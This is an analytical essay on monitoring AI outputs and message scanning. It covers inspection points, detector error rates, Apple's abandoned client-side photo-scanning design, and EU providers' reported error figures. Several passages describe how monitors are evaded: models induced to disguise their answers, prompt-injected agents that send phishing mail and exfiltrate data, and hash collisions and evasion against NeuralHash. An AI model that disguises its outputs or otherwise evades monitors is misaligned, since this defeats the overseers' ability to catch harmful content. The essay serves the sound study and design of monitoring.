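# Monitoring AI outputs that may be encrypted or obfuscated

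## What an output monitor reads and how its errors are counted

Output monitoring means checking what an AI system produces against a policy, before or after it reaches the recipient. The policy might forbid instructions for building a weapon, sexual images of children, a customer's bank details, or a command that wipes a company's files. A separate program, the monitor, reads the traffic and can block it, and people sometimes review what it flags. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes monitoring as the outer of two layers of defence. The inner layer is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which the paper calls brittle.

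All of this assumes the monitor can read the traffic. If the content is in code or encrypted, a monitor may pass it because nothing in it looks forbidden. This is a fairly new problem for builders of AI systems, but governments have disputed access to encrypted communications since the early 1990s. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Landau, 2021) recounts that in 1992 the FBI warned that encryption would make 60 percent of criminal wiretaps useless within three years. The US government then promoted Clipper, which encrypted phone calls but split each key between two government agencies. Neither industry nor other countries would use it. Later the FBI asked for "exceptional access", meaning strong encryption with a way in for lawful searches, and technologists answered that nobody could build this without making everyone less secure. The current proposal is client-side scanning, which leaves the encryption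 alone and examines content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos on the phone was the first concrete design.

That dispute has produced a kind of evidence that AI monitoring mostly lacks. Providers have scanned billions of items, and Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases of child abuse material in a single year, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the technical report that Landau's essay accompanies. *Weakening end-to-end encryption considered harmful* (Rashid, May-Chahal and Peersman, 2025) describes how offenders adapted to scanning, leaving ordinary websites for file-sharing networks when detection improved, and then moving to hidden services when the police followed. However, the paper also points out that nobody has run an independent, public evaluation of the industry's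 automated tools, so outsiders depend largely on what the developers choose to publish.

### From the prompt to the effect

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise a customer's file and email the summary to a supplier, and company policy forbids sending customers' bank details outside the company. A program could examine the content at several inspection points between the request and the supplier's screen. These points differ a good deal in what is visible there.

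A prompt filter checks the user's request, which is innocent in this case, so the filter would rightly let it through. The bank details are in the file, which the assistant has not opened yet.

As the model reads and writes, the numbers inside its neural network, called activations, carry information about the content before any of it appears as text. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on these activations, can score an answer while the model is still writing it. Only whoever runs the model has access to the activations. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that too. It might find a line about including the account number so that the supplier can match a payment.

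The finished answer is the most familiar inspection point. An output filter, which some papers call a guard, is a program that checks a finished output and passes or blocks it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual commercial arrangement as a filter on the prompt, then the model, then a filter on the response. The paper objects that these filters have no access to what happens inside the model, and that an attack on the model has already succeeded by the time anything checks the response. The second objection is fair as a description of the model's state but less so as a description of the harm, because a response that the filter blocks reaches nobody.

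A chatbot only produces text, but an agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop and acts through other software, also makes tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to another program to do something, such as send an email. An action monitor is a program that checks each action of a running system and can stop it before it happens. Pramod and colleagues argue for monitoring at this point because an attacker's message does no damage until the agent acts on it. In one of their example runs, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and emails the stolen data out at message 68. A monitor that first flags the run at message 71 has classified it correctly, but too late to keep the data from being sent. *guardscope* (2026) mentions components that find and redact sensitive content in the data passing to and from tools, which is roughly what the bank-details policy requires.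 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that some developers instead require the user to confirm an agent's plan before it acts.

A checker on the network connection can see where data is going and how much of it there is, but usually can't read the content, which is encrypted by then, unless it holds the keys. The content is readable again on the recipient's device, and client-side scanning can operate there or on the sender's device. Bengio and colleagues describe similar monitoring points for AI systems and add the hardware, where monitoring can establish the conditions under which someone trains or runs a model but would not reveal what an email contained.

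### Who can still read hidden content

Encryption and obfuscation both defeat monitors, and people often speak of them together, but they fail differently and call for different remedies.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes encryption as a transformation of plaintext into ciphertext that conceals the original meaning. Decryption reverses the transformation but requires the key, so the meaning stays hidden from anyone without it, however capable their software.

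In end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys. Knodel, Celi and colleagues (2023), in *Definition of End-to-end Encryption*, a draft for the body that writes internet standards, define an "end" as something that sends or receives messages. If any other system on the path can decrypt the content, confidentiality is lost. The service that carries the messages still has access to metadata such as account names, times and message sizes. Scanning on the device is hard to classify under this definition because it leaves the mathematics of the encryption intact. Knodel and colleagues still consider it a violation of users' expectations, since it gives a third party access to what they wrote.

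A chatbot's model has to read the prompt to answer it, so the AI company is usually one of the endpoints of the conversation. Encryption protects the conversation as it crosses the internet, but the company has the plaintext on its servers and can inspect it there. A messaging service with end-to-end encryption cannot read its users' messages. This is the largest difference between the two fields, so conclusions from one may not apply to the other, although some AI services are now built so that the provider cannot read the conversation either.

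Obfuscation rewrites content so that some readers or filters fail to recognise it, though a better reader may still do so. Often the monitor just lacks context. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, found that attackers could get a model to disguise its answers, and that some of these answers made no sense without the prompt. They responded by showing the classifier the prompt and answer together.

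An operator can respond to obfuscation by improving the detector or giving it more to read. Neither step helps against encryption, where the only options are to get the key or to inspect the content at a point where it is in plaintext. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a disguise that depends on an earlier exchange the monitor never saw is nearly as hard for that monitor to read as a cipher. However, someone inspecting the place where that exchange happened could have read it.

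### Lists, classifiers and judges

The oldest kind of detector compares content with a list. For files, the usual method is hash matching, in which a program computes a short fingerprint of each file and looks it up in a list of fingerprints of known forbidden files. Abelson and colleagues explain that image scanners use perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or re-encodes a picture. They add that the provider doesn't need the forbidden images, only a list of fingerprints from an organisation with legal cover to keep the images. For text, the list may contain words. Europol was using a list of some 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns, and Abelson and colleagues expected that such a list on everyone's phone would flag many hunters, gun collectors and novelists.

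A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely content is to belong to a forbidden category. Unlike a list of known material, it can recognise material nobody has seen before. Abelson and colleagues stress that the two methods have much in common. Both need unencrypted content, both sometimes flag innocent material, and from the outside both work the same way, taking in plaintext and returning a verdict.

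The third kind of detector is a second language model acting as judge. AlignmentCheck, for example, gives a model the original request and a record of the agent's actions, and has it decide whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. Judges overlap with classifiers, since guard models such as Llama Guard are language models tuned to read a policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe". A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to decide. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on prompt injection, in which a hostile instruction arrives inside an email or web page that the agent reads. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation were barely better than chance at ranking hijacked runs above harmless ones (0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while those that judged the agent's action reached 0.99.

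Judges are slow and expensive to run, so operators put cheaper detectors in front of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews work in which probes on the activations screen all traffic and pass only the suspicious part to a language model. If a probe flags something by mistake, the extra check uses some compute, but the user still gets an answer unless the language model also flags it.

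A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its output rarely matches anything on a list of known items. Experience with classifiers in message scanning therefore applies to AI better than experience with hash matching. All three kinds make errors, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies no filter can judge every output correctly.

### How the errors add up

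Recall is the share of forbidden items that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are forbidden. The base rate is the share of all items that are forbidden, so it depends on the traffic, not the detector.

Take 10,000 messages, of which 10 are forbidden, and a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

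| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Permitted | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All messages | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Recall, from the first row, is 9 out of 10. Precision, from the first column, is 9 out of about 109, or roughly 8%, so about eleven of every twelve alerts concern someone who did nothing wrong. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is not a useful measure here, because a program that never flags anything would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.0% for this detector.

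In general, write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and p for the base rate. Out of N messages, pN are forbidden and the detector flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are permitted and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Divide the true flags by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Some papers, such as *PreAct-Bench* (2026), write this with sensitivity in place of recall and specificity in place of 1 − f. When forbidden items are rare, lowering the false positive rate can improve precision far more than raising recall. Perfect recall in the example would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. For half the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, eleven times lower.

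Published tests tend to hide how low a detector's precision can be when attacks are rare, because their test sets contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They calculated that one of their own detectors, which did respectably on the usual measures, would have a precision of 0.076 if 2% of sessions were attacks, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. That precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending only on how many of the harmless sessions looked suspicious. A false positive rate therefore depends partly on the harmless traffic used to measure it, and a rate from one service may not hold at another.

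*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue, shows that a monitor's precision depends heavily on both the detector and the base rate. Its rule-based detector caught 86% of rogue runs but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. A language model used as a judge caught 95.4% and flagged 5.6%. With 8.1% of runs rogue, as in the test set, the judge's precision is 60%, against 8.9% for the rules. The paper calls 8.1% realistic, but it seems high for most deployments. If one run in a thousand were rogue, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give the judge a precision below 2%.

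An operator can estimate false positives by reviewing the flags, but forbidden items that the monitor misses usually go unnoticed. Recall is therefore measured on test sets, which do not adapt to the detector as attackers can. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adjust to the detector, and their own experiments assume that attackers do not adjust. Pramod and colleagues say that benchmark results probably overstate real safety, for much the same reason.

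Hidden content lowers precision as well as recall. If five of the ten forbidden messages in the example are unreadable to the monitor, it catches four or five instead of nine. The hundred false flags remain, so precision drops to about 4%. Flagging everything unreadable would raise recall to around 95%, but it would also add false flags, because people send password-protected invoices and odd file formats for ordinary reasons. If just 1% of the permitted messages are unreadable, the false flags double to about 200, and around 95% of alerts are false.

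## Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* recounts that Apple announced three child-safety features on 5 August 2021. One would warn children about nude pictures in the Messages app, and another would change how Apple's search tools responded to queries about child sexual abuse material. The third was client-side scanning. Before an iPhone uploaded a photo to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo library, it would compare the photo with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple delayed this feature within a month and dropped it in December 2022 without releasing it.

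Apple held copies of these photos on its servers and could have scanned them there, as other providers do. Apple's public summary, *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), presents matching on the phone as more private, because Apple would see something only when a person had a collection of known abuse images. The design reveals less than scanning everyone's photos on a server, but more than a service that encrypts end to end and doesn't scan at all. Much of the argument that followed was between people who compared the plan with different alternatives.

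### How the matching was to work

The fullest description of the design is a security review from Apple (2021). MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) dates it to 13 August and says that it was meant to address the concerns of the previous week. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.)

Apple would collect hashes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold abuse images, and from at least one organisation under a different government. It would keep only the hashes that both had supplied. It would then encrypt this list and ship the same copy to every user in the world as part of the operating system.

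When someone uploaded a picture to iCloud Photos, the phone would compute its perceptual hash with an algorithm called NeuralHash. Some perceptual hashing algorithms give similar pictures hashes that are only close to each other. NeuralHash was supposed to give a resized, slightly cropped or black-and-white copy exactly the same hash as the original, so comparing pictures only required checking whether their hashes were equal. Apple stressed that NeuralHash is not a classifier. Nobody had trained it on abuse images, and it cannot identify what a picture shows.

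The next step was a blinded comparison using private set intersection, which lets two parties find what their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the protocol, which works with points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily add such points or multiply one by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication. Apple picks a secret number α. H(x) is the point that corresponds to a hash x, and G is a fixed public point. For every hash x on the list, Apple puts the point P = αH(x) on the phone, along with L = αG. Without α, the phone's owner can't turn P back into x.

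For a photo with hash y, the phone goes to the place in the table where y would be if it were on the list and takes the point P stored there. (There are two such places, and the phone treats both the same way.) It picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

Q = βH(y) + γG

S = βP + γL

It then encrypts a record of the photo with a key derived from S, and sends Apple the encrypted record and Q, but not S. Apple multiplies Q by α. If the photo is on the list, P equals αH(y), and so

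S = βαH(y) + γαG = α(βH(y) + γG) = αQ

which gives Apple the key. If the photo isn't on the list, S is a random point with no relation to Q, and the record stays closed. The phone goes through the same steps in both cases, so its owner gets no sign of the result.

Apple called the encrypted record a safety voucher. It contained a "visual derivative" of the photo, such as a low-resolution copy, inside a second layer of encryption. Apple could open this layer only if the account had enough matches. The phone would split the key into shares and put one share in each voucher, using threshold secret sharing. In Apple's example, a secret is split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten, so any ten shares can rebuild the secret, but nine reveal nothing about it. Apple expected to set its own threshold at 30 matches. The phone would also mix in dummy vouchers that looked like matches, so that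 Apple could not count the real matches in an account below the threshold.

Once an account's matches passed the threshold, Apple's servers could open the matching vouchers, but no others. The servers would check the low-resolution copy in each one with a second, independent perceptual hash, and human reviewers would look at the copies that matched again. If the reviewers confirmed that the pictures showed abuse, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police.

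### How a threshold gets to one in a trillion

Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and found 3 false matches with NCMEC's list. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be safe, Apple assumed a false match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate it had measured, and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

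At Apple's assumed rate of one false match per million photos, a library of 100,000 innocent photos would contain 0.1 false matches on average. If false matches are independent, the chance of flagging the account depends on the threshold as follows.

| Matches needed | Chance of flagging the innocent account |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.015% |
| 5 | about 1 in 13 million |
| 8 | about 1 in 4 trillion |

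With n photos and a false match rate of f, the chance of at least t false matches is roughly (nf)^t / t! when nf is small. A threshold of eight matches would have been enough for this library. Apple chose a threshold of 30 because it assumed a library larger than any that existed. Eric Rescorla, then at Mozilla, notes in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* that the size of that assumed library can be calculated from Apple's figures. He doesn't do the calculation, which gives about six million photos.

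The one-in-a-trillion figure depends heavily on the assumption that a false match on one photo in a library does not make a false match on another more likely. That is doubtful for real libraries, because people take many shots of the same scene, and a perceptual hash is designed to give near-identical pictures the same value. In the protocol of Bhowmick and colleagues, two photos with the same hash but different identifiers count as two matches. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 100,000 photos were 2,500 bursts of 40 near-identical frames. One falsely matched burst would then be enough to cross the threshold, and the chance of that is about 1 in 400. No real library is that repetitive, and the second hash and the reviewers would probably catch the mistake before anyone reported the account. Still, the one-in-a-trillion figure came from a model of people's photo libraries, and Apple had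 not measured it.

The calculation also assumes that the false match rate holds for whatever a particular person photographs. Within days, the privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis objected in *Revisiting First Impressions* that the hash might not work equally well on all kinds of image, and that Apple had not described its 100 million test photos or given the size of the list.

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash gives different, unmodified photos of faces the same hash far more often than it would if its values were evenly spread. The values are 96 bits long, so with an even spread, the first shared hash would be expected after about 2^48 images, or 280 trillion. They found several matching pairs after 2^16 face photos, about 65,000. This can't be converted directly into a rate of false accusations, because they counted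 a match between any of the roughly two billion pairs those photos form, whereas Apple's system compares photos with a fixed list. But it does suggest that errors cluster in pictures of people, which many libraries are full of. The researchers also found a high rate of missed matches, in which altered copies of a picture did not keep its hash as they should have. They report that Apple reproduced all of their results and was looking for solutions.

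Child-protection bodies base their case for accuracy on longer experience with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash. According to *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, NCMEC claims a false positive rate below one in a trillion and says that PhotoDNA misses fewer than 2% of known images. The paper advises caution because most such studies are unpublished and the details of this one are missing. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also found different pictures with very similar PhotoDNA values. This took roughly 25,000 to 130,000 images, depending on how similar the values had to be. The next section covers error rates from scanning in everyday use.

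A threshold also lowers recall. Apple's planned system would never have flagged someone with 29 known abuse images. Whether it flagged someone with a larger collection would have depended on how many images the hash missed. In *Apple’s CSAM detection technology*, an assessment published by Apple, the computer vision professor Forsyth (2021) calls the false negative rate "moderate" without giving a number. Forsyth judges the system nearly certain to catch anyone who tries to store many known images, which seems right if "many" means hundreds. If the hash recognised half of all known images, someone with 100 would almost always cross the threshold, but someone with 40 hardly ever would.

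### The cipher survives but the confidentiality does not

Fourteen computer scientists published *Bugs in Our Pockets* in October 2021, two months after Apple's announcement. Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of public-key encryption, were among them. The paper covers client-side scanning in general, with Apple's plan as the main example.

Abelson and colleagues first argue that preserving end-to-end encryption is "moot" if software has already searched the message for targeted content. They are replying to supporters of client-side scanning, who say it preserves this encryption because it leaves the cipher unchanged. Knodel and colleagues similarly object that scanning gives a third party access to what users wrote. Unlike antivirus software, which searches a device on the owner's behalf, this scanner works against the owner. Abelson and colleagues conclude that scanning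 every device is bulk interception and that the law should treat it like wiretapping.

Scanning on the phone goes further than a wiretap in one respect, because it can reach files that the owner never sends to anyone. Apple's version covered only photos on their way to iCloud. Rescorla thought this limit would be easy to remove, since the reviewers worked from the low-resolution copy in the voucher and didn't need the original to be in iCloud. Scanning is also much cheaper. Searching one more phone with a scanner that is already installed costs almost nothing, while the average American wiretap in 2020 cost $119,000, according to the later journal version of Abelson and colleagues' report. They argue that the expense of searches is one of the ways democracies restrain the state.

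Apple answered that the design reveals nothing about other content, and the cryptography supports this. Bhowmick and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that even a server that breaks the protocol's rules obtains nothing beyond the intended output. Forsyth also expected people with no abuse images to lose little or no privacy. However, the proof holds for whatever list Apple loads onto the phone and does not cover how a picture gets onto that list, so it does not address the critics' main worry, which is about later additions to the list.

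### What could be added to the list

*Bugs in Our Pockets* also argues that only policy would limit the scanner to abuse images, and that a software update could extend it beyond still pictures. The European Union was already asking for tools against terrorism and organised crime as well as abuse. Abelson and colleagues expected courts to order the blocking of intimate pictures posted without consent, and copyright owners to sue after that. Their precedent is Green Dam, software that China required on every PC sold there from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam was a state project, so it is better evidence of what governments want from a scanner than of how a private company's scanner would expand.

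Apple planned several safeguards against governments using the system to find political photos. The list would include only hashes supplied by organisations in at least two countries. All users would have the same list, and Apple would publish a fingerprint of it so that anyone could check the copy on their own phone. If the hash of an ordinary political photo got onto the list anyway, Apple's reviewers would see that the photo didn't show abuse and would not report the account. A government would therefore have to corrupt organisations in two countries and coerce Apple's reviewers. Apple also said it would refuse any request to add other material to the list.

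Critics questioned each of these safeguards. Two governments can cooperate, and Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do with a list submitted jointly by Russia and Belarus. Rescorla points out in Educated Guesswork that a single worldwide list could still contain entries meant for one country, and Apple's servers could sort the matches afterwards. Anyone checking the published fingerprint has to trust the phone that displays it. Apple's promise to refuse was also open to doubt, because the company had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company and removed a voting app linked to the opposition politician Alexei Navalny from its Russian store.

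The safeguards would probably have made it difficult for a single government to misuse the system secretly. They offer much less protection against a law that openly orders Apple to change the system, because Apple chose all of them and could reverse them. Lewis noticed that the two-country rule was not in the original description and that Apple added it a week later, after the criticism. The change was an improvement, but it showed how quickly Apple could change the rules. Since the system never ran, nobody can say whether its scope would have grown.

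### The detector in the hands of the person inspected

The third argument is that client-side scanning gives everyone a copy of at least part of the detector, including the people it is supposed to catch. A provider that scans on its own servers can keep the algorithm secret, compare content across millions of accounts, and retrain its filters every day.

Outsiders took barely two weeks to recover a version of NeuralHash that was already present in Apple's operating system, according to Abelson and colleagues. Within 48 hours of its publication, others had produced harmless images that matched the hash of a different picture. Such false matches could flood the reviewers or cast suspicion on someone who received the images. Abelson and colleagues also cite experiments on perceptual hashing in which 99.9% of the images could escape detection after changes that people would hardly notice. A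 detector loose enough to catch the altered copies would have flagged too many other pictures for any team to review. Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure does not apply to these attacks. Rescorla says the calculation is reasonable when nobody is trying to defeat the system but fails completely otherwise.

Apple had two reasonable defences against deliberate false matches, the second hash and the human reviewers. The second hash is useful only if it stays secret. Rescorla thought it less exposed because it would run on servers, where Apple could also replace it without changing anything on people's phones. But the second hash cannot recover a match that the first one missed, because Apple cannot open a voucher that didn't match. Forsyth argued that offenders could not find out which images were safe to upload because they would get no feedback. They would indeed not see the match result, but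 people who had the algorithm could study it without feedback from Apple. Bhowmick and colleagues also concede that the protocol guarantees a correct count only if the phone follows it. A phone that doesn't can hold back some of its data and cause an undercount.

In a service with end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices have plaintext to inspect. Scanning there lets the monitor read the content again, but the person being inspected then has the detector and controls the machine it runs on. Many offenders might not take advantage of this. Facebook makes millions of reports a year even though its users could expect it to scan their uploads, which suggests that many offenders make little effort to hide. Scanning on the device is least effective against people who adapt, and they are likely to include the more serious offenders.

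A classifier on the device would be more vulnerable than a list of hashes, because someone with a copy can test it as often as they like and may be able to extract examples of the material used to train it. Abelson and colleagues know of only one real defence, which is to run the model on a server and watch for suspicious series of queries. An AI company that checks answers on its own servers already has this protection, and would lose it by moving the monitor to customers' devices.

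### Why Apple withdrew the plan

Apple announced on 3 September 2021 that it would delay the launch. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had organised protests, and it says its petition to Apple's executives had more than 60,000 signatures. Abelson and colleagues praise Apple for publishing its design in advance and for postponing the launch after researchers demonstrated attacks on NeuralHash.

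Not all child-safety groups were enthusiastic either. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Apple's Curate's Egg*, written for the SafeToNet Foundation, Fairbrother (2021) welcomed the announcement "broadly but not unquestionably", and complained that Apple's plans as a whole seemed to hide vital information about offenders from the police.

In December 2022 Apple cancelled the tool, saying that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data" (KSL NewsRadio, *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*). It gave little further explanation at the time. Apple gave its reasons in August 2023, after Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, wrote to ask it to restore the plan. She argued that the plan would have removed millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud, and that detecting them respects the privacy of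 the victims they show.

In its reply, Apple (2023) concluded that it could not build the system in practice without endangering its users' security and privacy. It said that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. Scanning for one kind of content would also make bulk surveillance possible and create pressure to search other kinds of content and other encrypted services. Apple asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity. Two years earlier, it had answered that question with its list of safeguards, so it had largely accepted its critics' view.

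Apple also wrote that scanning on other platforms had implicated innocent parents over ordinary pictures of their babies. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023) lists this among the company's main reasons. It is a weaker argument against Apple's design, because a parent's new photo is not on any list of known images and would match only through a hashing error. Wrongly flagging such photos is more typical of classifiers that look for new material. Apple did not withdraw the one-in-a-trillion figure in the letter or say that NeuralHash was too inaccurate.

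Apple continued to examine pictures on the phone. It released the warnings in Messages in December 2021 as Communication Safety, and by 2023 they were on by default for children's accounts and also covered video. A classifier on the device checks for nudity and warns the child, and Apple gets no access to the content. NeuralHash is also still on Apple's devices, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, and Apple has not disclosed its purpose.

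## Error rates measured when providers scan unencrypted messages in the EU

Apple never deployed its scanner, so nobody measured how often it would have flagged the wrong person. Other companies have scanned email and messages for years on their own servers, where the content is unencrypted, and the European Union requires some of them to report the results.

EU privacy law forbids companies to monitor people's messages without their consent. In 2021 the EU made a temporary exception that let messaging and webmail services keep scanning voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. The exception lapsed on 3 April 2026 (Meister, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, 2026). Lawmakers renewed it in July, and it now runs until 2028 (CNA, *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*, 2026).

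Companies that rely on the exception must report each year on what they scanned, what they found and how often they were wrong. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (COM(2025) 740, 2025) compiles the 2023 and 2024 figures from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers. It is one of the few public records of how message scanning performs in practice, but the companies calculated their error figures in different ways, and none of them calculated a false positive rate.

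### What each company divided by what

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Counted as errors | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm | All flagged items |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored and account actions reversed | All items Meta acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action | All flagged cases |
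| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Account actions reversed | Appeals |
| Microsoft | no figure | no figure | | |

Google's figure is the easiest to interpret. Its hash matching flagged 1,834 items in 2024, and reviewers confirmed all but 10, a precision of 99.5%. The improvement on 2023 amounts to eight fewer mistakes and could be chance. Google also uses classifiers to look for new material, but its error figure covers only hash matching.

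Meta counted a mistake only if a user appealed and won. In 2024 users appealed over about 76,900 of the 1.5 million items, roughly 5%, and Meta restored 1,800, which is 2.3% of the appealed items and 0.12% of all the items. The 0.12% figure is probably too low, because some of the items nobody appealed over were presumably mistakes too. People who know they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, which suggests that the true share is below 2.3%. But it could be higher, because some innocent people will have given up and Meta was judging its own decisions.

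Yubo's 13%, the share of flags on which moderators took no action, is the only figure for software that looks for previously unidentified abuse. The Commission is inconsistent about what this figure covers. The stated calculation refers to cases flagged as grooming, meaning attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes, while a comment beside it also mentions new abuse images.

LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0%, but the calculation was zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Microsoft told the Commission that it had too little data to calculate an error rate, though it had reversed decisions about 34 items.

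These differences in method make the companies' figures useless for comparison. By Meta's method, Yubo's error rate for 2024 would be 0% instead of 13%, because 31 users complained and none got their account back. Google reported 503 accounts that year and reinstated 19 after appeals, so its error rate would be nearly 4% by account instead of 0.54% by item. That comparison is rough because Google may have closed some of the 19 accounts the year before, and the Commission doesn't know why Google reinstated them.

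Google's 10 unconfirmed items are a reasonable count of false positives, but the false positive rate cannot be calculated because Google did not tell the Commission how many items it scanned. The rate would be one in 10 million if Google scanned 100 million items and one in 100 million if it scanned a billion, while the published 0.54% would be the same in both cases. Multiplying 0.54% by the number of messages that Europeans send would therefore not give the number of false accusations, and the figure does not mean that Google's detector is wrong about one message in 185.

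None of the companies measured missed cases either. Every ratio starts from content that a detector flagged or a company acted on, so a detector's recall could halve without changing the published figure. The material Meta found in the EU fell from 3.6 million items to 1.5 million in a year, while its error ratio improved from 0.32% to 0.12%. The Commission gives no reason for the fall. Part of it may have come from Meta losing the ability to scan many messages after it began encrypting Messenger chats end to end by default in December 2023.

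### A classifier on 9.6 billion items

Only Microsoft and LinkedIn reported how much they scanned. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or 2.7 in a million. The share was the same in 2023, when it processed 11.7 billion items. LinkedIn processed about 24 million images and videos from the EU in 2024 and identified one as abuse material.

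Suppose that Microsoft ran a classifier over the same 9.6 billion items to look for new material. This classifier is hypothetical, and a generous version of it would have perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a rate that the Commission quotes for a commercial product. If 26,000 items were forbidden, it would flag all of them, along with about 9.6 million permitted ones:

precision = 26,000 / (26,000 + 9,600,000) ≈ 0.27%

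That is about 370 false flags for every true one. For half the flags to be true, the false positive rate would have to be about 2.7 in a million, the same as the base rate.

The true base rate is unknown. The 26,000 items are those Microsoft's detectors found, and they were probably mostly known images, since the Commission mentions classifiers only for Google and Yubo. Microsoft must have missed some new material and altered copies of old material, so the last column of this table assumes ten times as many forbidden items.

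| False positive rate | False flags in a year | Precision with 26,000 forbidden items | Precision with 260,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.6 million | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 960,000 | 2.6% | 21% |
| 0.001% | 96,000 | 21% | 73% |
| 2.7 in a million | 26,000 | 50% | 91% |

The uncertainty about the base rate affects how many flags would be true, but forbidden items would have to be about 370 times as common as the ones Microsoft found for half of the 0.1% classifier's flags to be true. On LinkedIn, the same classifier would raise about 24,000 false flags a year, and only one true flag if the one item LinkedIn found was the only one there. An AI company that used a similar classifier to check billions of answers for something equally rare would also get far more false flags than true ones.

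A real operator would not accept these results and would raise the classifier's threshold so that it flagged only the most obvious cases, which would improve precision but lower recall. Yubo may have done something like this. Its precision of 87% is far higher than any in the first row of the table, although a social app for young people probably also has a much higher base rate of grooming than Microsoft's services have of abuse images. Without figures for missed cases, outsiders can't tell how much of Yubo's precision came from its users, how much from good software and how much from not flagging doubtful cases.

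### Two accuracy figures in the Commission's report

The 0.1% comes from a passage about Thorn, an American non-profit that supplies detection software. The Commission writes that Thorn's classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But precision depends on the base rate and the false positive rate does not, so one cannot simply mean the other. Putting both numbers into the formula for precision, with r for recall and p for the base rate, gives

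0.99 = rp / (rp + 0.001(1 − p))

This holds when p is 9% with perfect recall, or 11% with 80% recall. The two figures are therefore consistent only if roughly one item in ten is forbidden. That could easily be true of a test set, or of files from a site already under suspicion, and Thorn may have measured both numbers correctly on such a collection. In Microsoft's stream, one in 370,000 items was identified. A classifier with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of about one in 37 million to reach 99% precision there.

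The Commission also puts the false positive rate of Microsoft's PhotoDNA at no more than 1 in 50 billion "on the basis of testing". Its source is 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA. NCMEC's figure for the same system is at least twenty times lower, so nobody seems to know the rate very precisely.

Both figures estimate how often an innocent picture matches a hash on the list by chance. At 1 in 50 billion, Microsoft would get a false match about once every five years across everything it scans. Google's reviewers rejected 10 matches in one year in the EU alone. At PhotoDNA's supposed rate, Google would have had to scan around 500 billion items to get that many accidental matches. The comparison is loose because Google has its own matching tools, but accidental matches are probably not the main source of error.

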